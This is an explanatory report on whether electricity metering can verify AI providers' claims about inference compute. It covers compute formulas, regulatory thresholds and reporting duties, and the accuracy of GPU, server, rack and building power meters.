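# Can metered electricity verify what AI providers say about their inference compute?

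## What is an inference compute claim, and what would it take to verify one?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, as distinct from training it. Chatbot answers and the steps a coding assistant takes are all inference, which consists of arithmetic on specialised chips in data centres. An inference compute claim is a provider's statement of how many arithmetic operations it performed for inference over a given period, and for which model, site or customer. For instance, a company might state that it used no more than 10²⁴ operations last month to serve one of its models.

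Outsiders can do little to check such a statement because the provider supplies all the logs, software counters and customer records behind it. Electricity may be an exception, since chips cannot compute without drawing power and an inspecting party can put its own meter on the cable. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) identifies power as the physical signal most directly linked to computation, because every operation uses energy. It is less clear whether anyone can convert the meter reading into a number of operations. Existing legal thresholds apply to training compute, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability increasingly comes from computing at the inference stage, which gives regulators a reason to want a count of those operations.

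### From a question to an answer

When a user types a question to a chatbot, software splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes and that most providers bill by. The model then works in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. An article in ACM Queue describes this step as efficient and compute-intensive. In decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it.

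During prefill the model also stores two kinds of intermediate result, keys and values, for every input token. This store is called the KV cache. Each decode step reads the cache and adds an entry to it. According to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026), these reads load the chip's memory so heavily that, with long contexts, memory speed limits decoding more than arithmetic speed does.

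If the user asks a follow-up question, the new input begins with the whole earlier conversation. A server that still holds the cache for that part can skip its prefill, and the tokens in that part are called cached tokens. They require less compute than uncached input tokens, but the model still has to read their stored results for every new token it generates.

A chip that decoded for one user at a time would leave most of its arithmetic capacity idle, so servers process many users' requests together, which is called batching. As imec's *What is your GPU* explains, each decode step then yields one new token for every request in the batch, and each request keeps its own cache. The memory available for these caches limits the batch size. Batching complicates metering because the power a chip draws at any moment serves many requests, perhaps from different customers.

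### From one request to many calls

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in the company's coding agent. The software turns the user's input into a prompt and queries the model. If the model calls a tool, such as a command that runs a test, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Each query includes everything added so far, so the volume of text sent grows quadratically over a conversation (InfoQ, 2026). Without caching, long tasks would take a great deal of compute. Some agents also hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate model instance that runs its own loop.

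In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of 43 developers using coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each user request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The median request involved only two tool calls, but a long tail raised the average well above that, with one request in a hundred involving 113 or more. The median model call read 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, and wrote 214.

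Other traces also suggest that an agent task can involve many model calls, but the number varies widely. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) found that, at the median, tool results triggered model calls 20 times as often as users did. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reports 83.4 calls per session in Zhu and colleagues' trace, compared with 2.3 in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. But it also reports only 1.6 calls per session in another coding trace, recorded over two hours of real service. The short window may have cut long sessions into pieces. Either way, auditors have no standard figure for the number of calls in an agent task.

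### Operations and joules

An operation is one arithmetic step done by a chip. A multiply-add, the basic calculation in a neural network, counts as two operations. An operation on floating-point numbers is called a FLOP. A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A device that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. An inference compute claim concerns a total over some period, so the matching measurement is the energy used over that period, not a momentary reading in watts.

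Most estimates of operations start from the rule of thumb that a forward pass, in which one token goes through the model, takes about two operations per active parameter. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and the two operations are multiplying an input by the parameter and adding the product to a sum. The rule counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, bases its estimates of training compute on this rule. For a model with 8 billion active parameters, the rule gives 16 billion operations per token. A chat request with 1,000 tokens in and 100 out, close to the medians that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite for conversational use, then takes about 18 trillion operations.

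The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention grows with the length of the context. From the formulas of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, the cost of writing one token is roughly

operations per token ≈ 2*N* + 4*Ldc*

where *N* is the number of active parameters, *L* the number of layers, *d* the width of the vectors that pass between layers, and *c* the number of tokens in the context. Take Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each token of context adds about half a million operations. At 1,000 tokens the addition is 3 per cent and nobody need care. At about 30,000 tokens attention costs as much as everything the rule counts, and at 119,000, the median in the coding trace, it would cost nearly four times as much.

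Larger models reach the crossover at longer contexts, because the parameter term grows with the square of the width, while the attention term grows only in proportion to it. A model four times as wide, with the same proportions, would reach the crossover at around 120,000 tokens. This is consistent with Erben and colleagues' advice to use finer formulas once most sequences exceed 100,000 tokens. Some models attend to only part of their context and use less compute than the formula predicts, so an outsider who does not know the architecture cannot confidently make the correction.

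### Executed and required operations

Both terms in the formula count the operations the model needs in principle, but chips often execute more. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish "hardware operations", which the chip carries out, from "model FLOPs", which the algorithm requires. Only hardware operations use electricity, so only they affect a meter's reading.

In inference, much of the difference can come from the cache. Tiwari and colleagues describe how a server that runs short of memory discards some stored results. If the same conversation resumes, the server must either compute them again or fetch a copy from slower memory. Although the cache supplied 95.7 per cent of input tokens in the trace of Zhu and colleagues, misses caused 3.8 times more prefill than new input did. Many misses came after a pause while the user read or typed. A provider that counts only new input and one that counts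 everything its chips prefilled would therefore report very different figures for the same service, and both could be honest. Fetching a copy creates the opposite mismatch, since it uses energy but involves hardly any arithmetic.

A claim therefore has to state which count it uses. Required operations are easier to compare between providers, but a meter can test only executed operations. An auditor who converts between the two must justify the ratio used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests capping the number of executed operations that a provider may attribute to each required one. Under the strictest cap, one to one, an honest provider with frequent cache misses would appear to be hiding work.

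### What would refute a claim

Claims come in several forms, and evidence that sinks one may leave another untouched.

| Form of claim | Example | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Company total | "We used *X* operations last quarter" | Executed operations well above or below *X*, or a working site missing from the list |
| Figure for one model | "Model A used *X*" | Checked logs that give a different figure, or too little energy at the whole site for *X* |
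| Figure per task | "An average coding task takes *X*" | A fair sample of tasks, with all their calls, that averages something else |
| Ceiling | "No more than *X*" | Any work that lifts the total above *X* |
| Floor | "At least *X*" | Too few chips, hours or joules to have done *X* |

Per-task figures are the easiest to state misleadingly. At list prices, the mean cost of a request in Zhu and colleagues' trace would have been $1.01 and the median $0.33. A provider could call either figure "typical", and could also leave out subagents or failed attempts. A per-task claim is too vague to refute unless it defines the task and says which average it uses.

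Ceilings and floors suit a meter better, because each needs a test in one direction only. Suppose an auditor knows the lowest and highest energy that an operation can cost, *r*<sub>lo</sub> and *r*<sub>hi</sub>, and the lowest and highest energy that goes on overhead such as idling chips, *E*<sub>lo</sub> and *E*<sub>hi</sub>. For a measured total *E*:

- the ceiling is false if *E* > *r*<sub>hi</sub>*X* + *E*<sub>hi</sub>
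- the floor is false if *E* < *r*<sub>lo</sub>*X* + *E*<sub>lo</sub>

The first test follows the reasoning of Kimpson and colleagues that hidden work can only add energy, so only a high total is suspicious. In the second test, only a low total is suspicious. Any reading between the two limits is compatible with both claims, and this range can be large because the energy used per operation varies widely.

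Passing the test does not prove a claim. To support a ceiling, someone has to rule out other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a data centre might do this. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Some ceilings can be checked without a meter. An Nvidia A100 chip has a published peak of 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format, so 1,000 of them cannot exceed about 8 × 10²³ such operations in 30 days. Those chips would stay under a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations in that time even if they switched to a faster format.

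A high reading does not establish a floor either, because the chips could have used the electricity for anything. A provider with undeclared work to hide has a motive to overstate its declared work, since the inflated figures would account for the extra energy. Baker and colleagues list ways to do this, including claiming to have run a workload more times than it was run and submitting code padded with computations that never ran. They divide verification into confirming that declared uses are accurate and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. Verifying a floor or a per-task figure mainly requires the first, while verifying a company total or a ceiling requires both. Ruling out undeclared uses also means accounting for data centres that inspectors don't know about and therefore don't meter.

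### Honest error and misreporting

A provider can misstate its inference compute without lying. It may count tokens and apply the two-operations rule to a service with many long contexts, where the rule is inaccurate. Or it may multiply its number of chips by their peak rate, the hours they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak they actually achieved. Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs, since Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. For training runs, Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. There is less reason to expect such agreement for inference, because the chips are sometimes idle or waiting on memory.

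The remedies for honest error are fairly ordinary: a common counting method, disclosure of the inputs, and a comparison of the claimed compute with metered energy, using a typical number of joules per operation. A provider that had forgotten to count most of its agents' calls could well notice that its electricity bill was too high for the compute it had counted.

Detecting deliberate misreporting requires a different kind of test. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates cannot expose fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to each estimate. They distinguish providers that under-report from those that fail to declare work at all. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but a provider that halved its figure would stay within the range of honest disagreement.

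The auditor also can't use typical values against such a provider. The operator in Kimpson and colleagues' analysis controls the number formats, the data going through the chips, the clock speeds and the idle states, and sets them all so that hidden work uses as little electricity as possible. The auditor then has to use the extremes, *r*<sub>lo</sub> and *r*<sub>hi</sub>, so the same meter reading supports a much weaker conclusion.

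In re-execution, a verifier runs a sample of the declared work again on trusted hardware, so the check does not depend on the provider's arithmetic. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier may fail to reproduce an honest provider's results, because outputs can depend on the exact hardware and on its random behaviour. They think this randomness can be controlled with little overhead for inference. Verification also depends on who produced the figure being tested. Ansari separates the developer of a model from the deployer that runs it, and the two are often different companies. A developer may pass on a deployer's false figure in good faith, in which case the meter belongs at the deployer's site.

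## Does any rule depend on inference compute, and what must providers report now?

No major AI law in force in December 2026 appears to impose a duty on providers whose inference compute exceeds a set amount. Several rules use a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a legal or agreed duty applies, but they count training operations. In September 2026 Ansari compared the regimes of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none of the three has provisions on inference. The comparison leaves out US state laws, so a narrower rule could exist there. Providers must report little about inference, and lawmakers wrote most of the reporting duties for environmental reasons.

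### Thresholds that count training

The clearest threshold is in Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, as Erben and colleagues set out. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Usage can affect that decision because the criteria include a model's reach, but it does not count toward the threshold itself.

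The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the postponement of duties for high-risk systems as the most consequential change. The website Your AI Reference, in its summary of the political agreement, reports no change to the core duties of general-purpose model providers. Ansari's comparison, published after the amendment took effect, still lists the 10²⁵ threshold as in force.

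In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, even one used only for inference. A cluster running at that rate would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. However, companies did not have to report how much of a cluster's capacity they used for inference. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

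Training and inference overlap. Developers often run a trained model to produce material for further training, for instance by generating 100 answers and keeping the best one. Erben and colleagues would count inference techniques that are part of the training process, but would treat generating general-purpose training data as a separate activity. The chips do the same kind of work in both cases, so a provider could move operations from one category to the other in its accounts and no electricity meter would register the difference.

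### Why some researchers want inference counted

A threshold on training assumes that training fixes what a model can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this assumption is failing, because a model that spends more compute on a question can often give a better answer. He offers a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

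A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is at a tenth of the EU threshold. If it gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 powers of ten, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. The factor of 0.7 is a middle value, since the studies Ord cites support anything from 0.5 to 1. Even at 0.5, the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold.

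The argument is weaker where extra compute stops helping. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Still, OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The loophole exists as long as inference can make up for some training, even if larger training runs bring more than the modest gains reported when Ord wrote.

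### What an inference threshold would count

Adding inference compute to the existing threshold would change what the law regulates. Ord points out that current rules single out dangerous objects, whereas a rule that counted inference would depend on how people use those objects.

If a law applied a limit of 10²⁵ operations to all the inference a model ever performs, a small model could exceed it by answering only short chat requests. Each such request takes about 18 trillion operations on a model with 8 billion active parameters. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day, and with that much traffic the model would reach the limit in a little over seven months. A user who spent 100,000 times the usual compute on one dangerous task would add less than 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, too few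 to notice in the total. A limit per task would catch that user, but regulators would have to define a task and find every model call that belonged to it.

As a possible fix, Ord suggests that the law could cover all models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, plus those above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if their later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries. It would also make metering largely irrelevant, because the duty would depend on how a developer built the model, not on how much it ran.

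*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) proposes a scheme that does require measuring inference compute. Companies run closed models in the cloud, so the scheme would make cloud providers track large amounts of inference. They would report any customer whose inference compute passed some threshold above the compute used to train the model, unless the customer was a trusted party or had authorisation. Regulators could then investigate. On one reading of the proposal, a customer using a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would have to run more than 12,000 Nvidia A100 chips at their peak rate for a month before the cloud provider had to report it.

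Caputo acknowledges that the scheme is more intrusive than counting training runs, since someone has to learn what the compute was for, and that it may fail entirely if dangerous uses need no more compute than harmless ones. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run. Erben and colleagues leave inference out of their proposed threshold because a model's customers often decide how much inference to use, while the threshold applies to the model's developer. They say a combined measure could be useful in some settings.

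### The case against compute thresholds

Some critics would drop compute thresholds altogether. Erben and colleagues summarise the objections of the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that compute is an unreliable guide to capability because small models often outperform larger ones. She also argues that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold has a clear scientific basis, and that fixed thresholds go out of date. In her view, current policies do not specify how to count operations in different number formats, and they do not account for data quality or better methods.

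The replies are mostly persuasive for training compute. The Commission can designate a small but capable model, and regulators can revise the threshold. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, which does not require compute to track capability exactly.

These replies are weaker for inference. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins and knows it before release, but inference compute accumulates after release and depends on how much customers use the model. A large training run also indicates a well-funded developer at the frontier, while a large inference total may only indicate a popular product. A fixed inference threshold would also become outdated. Ansari reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and expects the inference compute needed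 for advanced capabilities to fall too. If it fell at the same rate, a threshold would be ten times too high after about two years.

A general law based on total inference compute therefore looks hard to defend. A ceiling for a particular site, model or agreement seems easier to defend because the parties can decide in advance what it covers and why they want it.

### Energy documentation under the AI Act

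The EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use. Under the amended Act, whose official text is on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation and make it available to authorities, though most open-source models are exempt. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, Annex XI requires this documentation to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

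A provider that does not know its energy figure may work it out from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. An auditor who wants to use energy to verify the provider's compute cannot treat a figure derived this way as independent evidence.

It is also uncertain whether the annex covers inference. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operations. Ebert and colleagues are more doubtful, because the relevant paragraph deals with developing a model. If they are right, a provider could lawfully document only its training energy.

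No common method of measurement existed when the duty began. *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act* (Kroet, 2024) reported that Commission officials were already planning secondary legislation on AI's environmental impact in 2024. In April and May 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to measure energy use, including for inference, and on a possible energy label. Standards bodies are working on the same problem. A French government overview lists a project at IEEE, the engineers' association, that aims to separate AI work from other computing on shared equipment. The project's proposed measures include operations per kilowatt-hour, which an auditor would need to convert a meter reading into a compute figure.

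### What the code of practice asks about inference

The only official document with an entry for inference compute is a form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), which providers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. In the form's energy section, providers enter the electricity used for training in megawatt-hours. For inference, they enter a "benchmarked amount of computation" in floating-point operations and describe the task and hardware behind the figure. The form's example task is generating 100,000 tokens, and its example hardware is 64 Nvidia A100 chips.

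The entry is therefore a benchmark for a stated task. It does not give the authorities the number of operations the provider performed or requests it served in a given month. According to a footnote, the drafters limited the item to information that depends on the model alone because energy use in inference also depends on other factors.

Even as a benchmark, the figure can vary with details that a provider might leave out. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, starting from an empty context, needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations to generate 100,000 tokens as 100 separate answers of 1,000 tokens each. It needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ to generate them as one continuous text, because attention requires more operations per token in a long context. Two providers could truthfully describe their task as "generating 100,000 tokens" and report figures that differ by a factor of 2.6.

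With a well-specified benchmark and reliable records of how many tokens the model processed and at what context lengths, an auditor could still roughly estimate the operations required and compare that estimate with the metered energy. The form does not collect those records.

Few people will see the benchmark. Providers prepare it for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which receive it only if the AI Office requests it and states a legal basis and a purpose. The authorities must keep it confidential. Under the form, neither customers who build products on the model nor outside researchers are entitled to see it.

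The code is also voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta has not signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that stay out must still comply with the Act, but they can do so in another way. Ebert and colleagues note that signatories may also leave. They might do so if they think an item goes further than the law, and the inference benchmark is an obvious candidate because its legal basis is in doubt. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office could begin enforcing the underlying rules for new models in 2026 and can do so for existing ones from 2027.

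### Energy reports from data centres

Other reporting rules apply to data centres rather than AI models. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres of 500 kilowatts or more must report sustainability indicators to a central database, which publishes only aggregates. Japan also requires large energy users, including data centres, to report their consumption and plans to improve efficiency.

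Such reports could give an auditor a starting point, but they cover everything in the building. Ebert and colleagues compare a data centre running efficient search software with one running AI models that produce long chains of reasoning. The two could report identical figures while using very different amounts of energy per query. An auditor also could not use the reports to separate training from inference, or one company's models from another's.

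Ebert and colleagues surveyed eleven jurisdictions and found none that requires public disclosure of the energy used for inference. US federal policy has moved away from environmental disclosure, and the states do not require it for individual models. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not energy or compute figures.

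The public gets only what providers choose to disclose. Google, for example, reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. It did not give the number of prompts, the average energy per prompt or a description of a representative prompt, so nobody can calculate total energy use from the median.

Ebert and colleagues want the EU to require much more. Providers would publish each AI system's annual energy use and the regions where they process queries. The annual energy figure would be easy to compare but hard for outsiders to check, so providers would also publish the number of queries, the spread of energy per query and the share of answers served from a cache. Outsiders could use these data to test whether the annual figure was plausible.

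These disclosures would bring an auditor closer to calculating inference compute, but they report energy, which the auditor would still have to convert into operations. In their proposal, Ebert and colleagues respond to worries about trade secrets by arguing that publishing energy data would not expose a provider's technical choices, because model design, batching, caching and cooling affect consumption in too many interacting ways. The same interactions would make it hard for an auditor to derive a reliable count of operations from an energy total.

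### Are token accounting and power monitoring ready to use?

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference by how close they are to practical use: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, or speculative. Fifteen are currently deployable, including token accounting for each request. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service all provide this accounting, and they count cached tokens and reasoning tokens separately.

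Power and cost monitoring at the inference stage is the only mechanism Ansari calls speculative. None of the four vendors gives a figure for the energy a request uses. All four account for cost, but a price does not separate the cost of electricity from the cost of chips and buildings.

The ratings measure only whether a major provider already has the commercial technology for a mechanism in production. They don't show that token counts work and power monitoring doesn't, or that the figures a mechanism produces are complete or honest. Token records still come from the provider's own systems.

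Ansari considers cheating separately, using twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability. Token accounting is adequate against three of the six combinations relevant to it, partly adequate against one and inadequate against two. Power monitoring is inadequate against all six that apply to it. No mechanism in the taxonomy is adequate against a company that runs models and has a state's resources behind it.

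The speculative rating, however, fits Ansari's own evidence poorly. On the scale, "speculative" is for ideas without a technical basis, yet Ansari acknowledges that data centres have power meters and that chips report their own power. By this account, the vendors' services lack energy figures because the vendors chose not to offer them. Ansari thinks EU reporting rules could move the rating to near-term within two years.

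Not every use of a meter depends on such a service. Ansari's category includes energy figures for single requests and customer accounts, which require dividing up the power used by shared chips. But an inspector testing a claim about a whole site can meter its electricity supply without waiting for a vendor to release a product.

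## What do energy meters in a data centre measure, and how accurately?

Electricity from the grid passes through transformers and backup supplies to a power distribution unit in each rack, which feeds the servers. Inside a server, power supply units turn alternating current into direct current, and voltage regulators beside the AI chip lower the voltage to the level the chip needs. A meter can sit at almost any point along this path. The further it is from the chip, the more its reading includes energy used by other equipment and lost as heat in conversion.

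Some meters keep a running total of energy, so an auditor can calculate the energy used in the period a claim covers by subtracting the reading at the start from the reading at the end. Others record power at intervals, so the auditor has to assume that power did not vary unusually between readings.

### The chip's own readings

An on-chip counter is a power or energy reading that the chip itself reports. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) is an unusually broad test of Nvidia's readings. The researchers took several boards apart and found a small resistor of known resistance in the supply line, with a circuit that measures the voltage across it to determine the current. The reading covers the whole board, including the chip's memory. Users get it from nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver, or from NVML, the software library that nvidia-smi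 uses.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPU boards with a program that switched between high and low power at regular intervals. Where they had physical access to the boards, they also measured the power supply with an external instrument. The A100 publishes a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages only 25 of those milliseconds. Power drawn during the other 75 milliseconds does not affect the reading. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over one second.

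The other error is in calibration. Nvidia specified an accuracy of within 5 watts in its documentation, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew with the load and was usually within 5 per cent, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700. Their reference instrument was rated as accurate only to within half an ampere, which is 4 per cent at 150 watts. This may explain some of the discrepancy, but not all of it, because different boards on the same test bench had different errors.

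To test how this affects energy figures, they ran nine ordinary programs, three of them neural networks. When they ran each program once and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figure was wrong by 39 per cent on average and by up to 70 per cent. They then repeated each program many times, added short delays to shift the work relative to the sampling window, and discarded the first readings. This cut the average error to about 5 per cent, nearly all of it calibration error.

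The 39 per cent figure comes from very short measurements, so it matters less for an audit. Over 30 days an A100 takes about 26 million of these partial samples, and with ordinary traffic the errors from the gaps should average out. Calibration error does not average out over time, because a board that reads 5 per cent low in the first hour will probably do so all month. Across thousands of boards these errors may partly cancel, though Yang and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed.

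Many data-centre chips also have a counter that keeps a running total of energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers this counter because power readings averaged over a second cannot resolve short bursts of decoding. It can be hard to tell whether a chip has one. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports finding the counter on a university's Blackwell server cards only by querying NVML directly, after nvidia-smi had indicated that it was missing. A running total removes the need to add up samples, but if it relies on the same resistor, it will have the same calibration error.

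### Tests on newer hardware

Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test of the H100 in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*. They connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100s and trained 500 small neural networks on one of the GPUs. The correlation between nvidia-smi readings and the meter's was only 0.64 over single passes through the training data, which averaged about 12 seconds, but 0.99 over whole training runs.

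The cause was the software, which was supposed to take ten samples a second but collected no more than ten samples in total in 39 per cent of the passes. When Kocher and colleagues read NVML directly in a smaller follow-up, the correlation for single passes rose to 0.99. So two people could read the same sensor through different tools and get different energy figures. Even a high correlation doesn't show that a sensor is accurate, because one that always read 10 per cent low could still score 0.99.

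*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compared on-chip and external power readings for two older Nvidia models, the L40 and the Quadro RTX 5000. The two readings rose together in a nearly straight line, separated by a constant gap for the power drawn by the rest of the computer. Kocher and colleagues found that the gap varied on their server. The power that no internal counter accounted for was 783 watts at idle and 941 watts when the processors and main memory were under heavy load. An auditor who measured the gap at idle and subtracted that figure from every later reading would be off by 158 watts under the heavy load.

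AMD's chips have different sensors. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) examines two supercomputers whose chips update a running energy total every millisecond. Separate sensors on the server's circuit board update every 100 milliseconds. In tests during product development, these board sensors were accurate to within 5 per cent on one machine and 1 per cent on the other. They read slightly higher than the chips' own counters because they sit before the last voltage conversion. On one of the machines, two of every four chips share their supply with network cards, which adds about 30 watts to their board readings. The researchers had to know the wiring to correct for this.

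A meter reading may also cover more hardware than its label suggests. Nvidia's GH200 puts a general-purpose processor and an AI chip in one package. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" reading, nominally for the AI chip, rose when only the processor was busy.

External tests are harder to find for the newest chips. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), a benchmark of Nvidia's B200 and B300, samples the board's own reading 20 times a second. On servers with several chips, it records only the first. Recording one chip is reasonable for comparing efficiency when all the chips do the same work, but an auditor could not assume that they do.

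### From the processor to the rack

The AI chips account for only part of a server's energy consumption. Intel processors have energy counters, called RAPL, that cover the processor and the main memory. Early versions estimated power from the processor's activity, but newer ones measure it. Kocher and colleagues report that researchers generally consider them accurate on servers. A small management computer on the main board reports the whole server's consumption through a standard interface such as IPMI or Redfish.

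Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, combined all three kinds of reading on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell chips. They read the chip and processor counters ten times a second and the management computer once a second. While a coding agent ran, the server drew 1,406 watts on average:

| Component | Power (watts) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI chips | 785 | 55.9% |
| Two processors | 333 | 23.7% |
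| Main memory | 14 | 1.0% |
| Fans, conversion losses and other parts | 274 | 19.5% |

Across all the workloads Luo and colleagues tested, the AI chips' own counters missed between 41 and 45 per cent of the server's energy. The processor counter and the management computer agreed on processor power to within 0.6 per cent, but both are part of the same server, and the researchers had no external meter to check the total.

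Their ratio does not apply to other servers. Eight H100s at their limit of 700 watts each would draw 5.6 kilowatts, about two-thirds of what a full H100 server uses under heavy load. If a provider reported only on-chip energy and an auditor scaled it up with the wrong ratio, they could easily disagree by 10 per cent or more.

The rack's power distribution unit, one step further up, is like a large extension lead with a built-in meter. Depending on the model, it can measure each server's supply separately or the rack as a whole. Its readings include the power supplies' losses, the fans and anything else plugged in. Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues (2024) warn in *MLPerf Power* that some sites measure only at this level, where one reading can cover several servers, including idle ones and ones doing unrelated work.

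### Why the rating plate is a poor substitute

The obvious way to estimate energy use without a meter is to multiply the number of servers by their rated power and the hours they ran. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) tested this on a server with eight H100s and a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, reading the rack's power unit every minute, in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*.

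| State of the server | Median power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 |
| Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.68 |
| Training the same classifier in large batches | 6.26 |
| Training a language model | 7.92 |
| Stress test of AI chips and processors together | 8.43 |

Even in a test meant to push every component to its limit, the server never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts, which is 18 per cent below its rating. At its rated power, it would use about 7,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 days. It would actually use about 5,700 if it trained the language model the whole time, and about 1,300 if it sat idle. An estimate based on rated power would be the same in both cases, so an auditor could not use it to tell whether the server was training or idle.

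A server's rated maximum power is useful only as a loose upper limit. If a claim would require more energy than the servers could draw at that maximum, it is false. To apply this test, the auditor has to count the servers, and the room's electrical capacity is a poor guide to their number. The racks in this study were sized for five such servers each, but Latif and colleagues concluded that each rack could take a sixth while keeping the planned safety margin.

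The two image classifiers also show a limit of metering. Both runs went through the same images 200 times, but the small-batch run took 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours, while the large-batch run took 5 hours and used 30. The meter recorded both correctly, and the fourfold difference is a problem only for converting joules into operations.

### The building meter and PUE

Where the site has its own grid connection, the electricity company's billing meter records all the electricity the building takes from the grid. The meter keeps a continuous running total of energy, and it has to be accurate because it determines the bill. The American standard for these meters, ANSI C12.20, has accuracy classes such as 0.2 and 0.5, named for the percentage error permitted under reference conditions. At a site drawing 100 megawatts, an error of 0.5 per cent is 500 kilowatts, enough to run about 60 of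 the H100 servers that Latif and colleagues tested.

The larger difficulty is that the building also contains cooling, lighting, backup supplies and perhaps offices. The usual correction is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy of the facility ÷ energy of its computing equipment

On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Babak Falsafi of the Swiss university EPFL gives typical PUEs of below 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and below 1.4 for international firms that rent out server space. An auditor could divide the building's total by the PUE to estimate what the computing equipment used. For the 100-megawatt site, a PUE of 1.1 gives 90.9 megawatts and a PUE of 1.2 gives 83.3. The difference is about what 900 H100 servers use, and 15 times the error of the billing meter. A provider could make its servers appear to use more electricity than they did by understating its PUE,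 or less by overstating it.

The operator also calculates the PUE itself, using its own measurement of the energy its computing equipment uses. The PUE therefore can't help an auditor check that measurement, and it is unnecessary if the auditor already trusts it. Tschand and colleagues exclude PUE from their benchmark partly because they consider it impractical to verify PUE claims from many companies.

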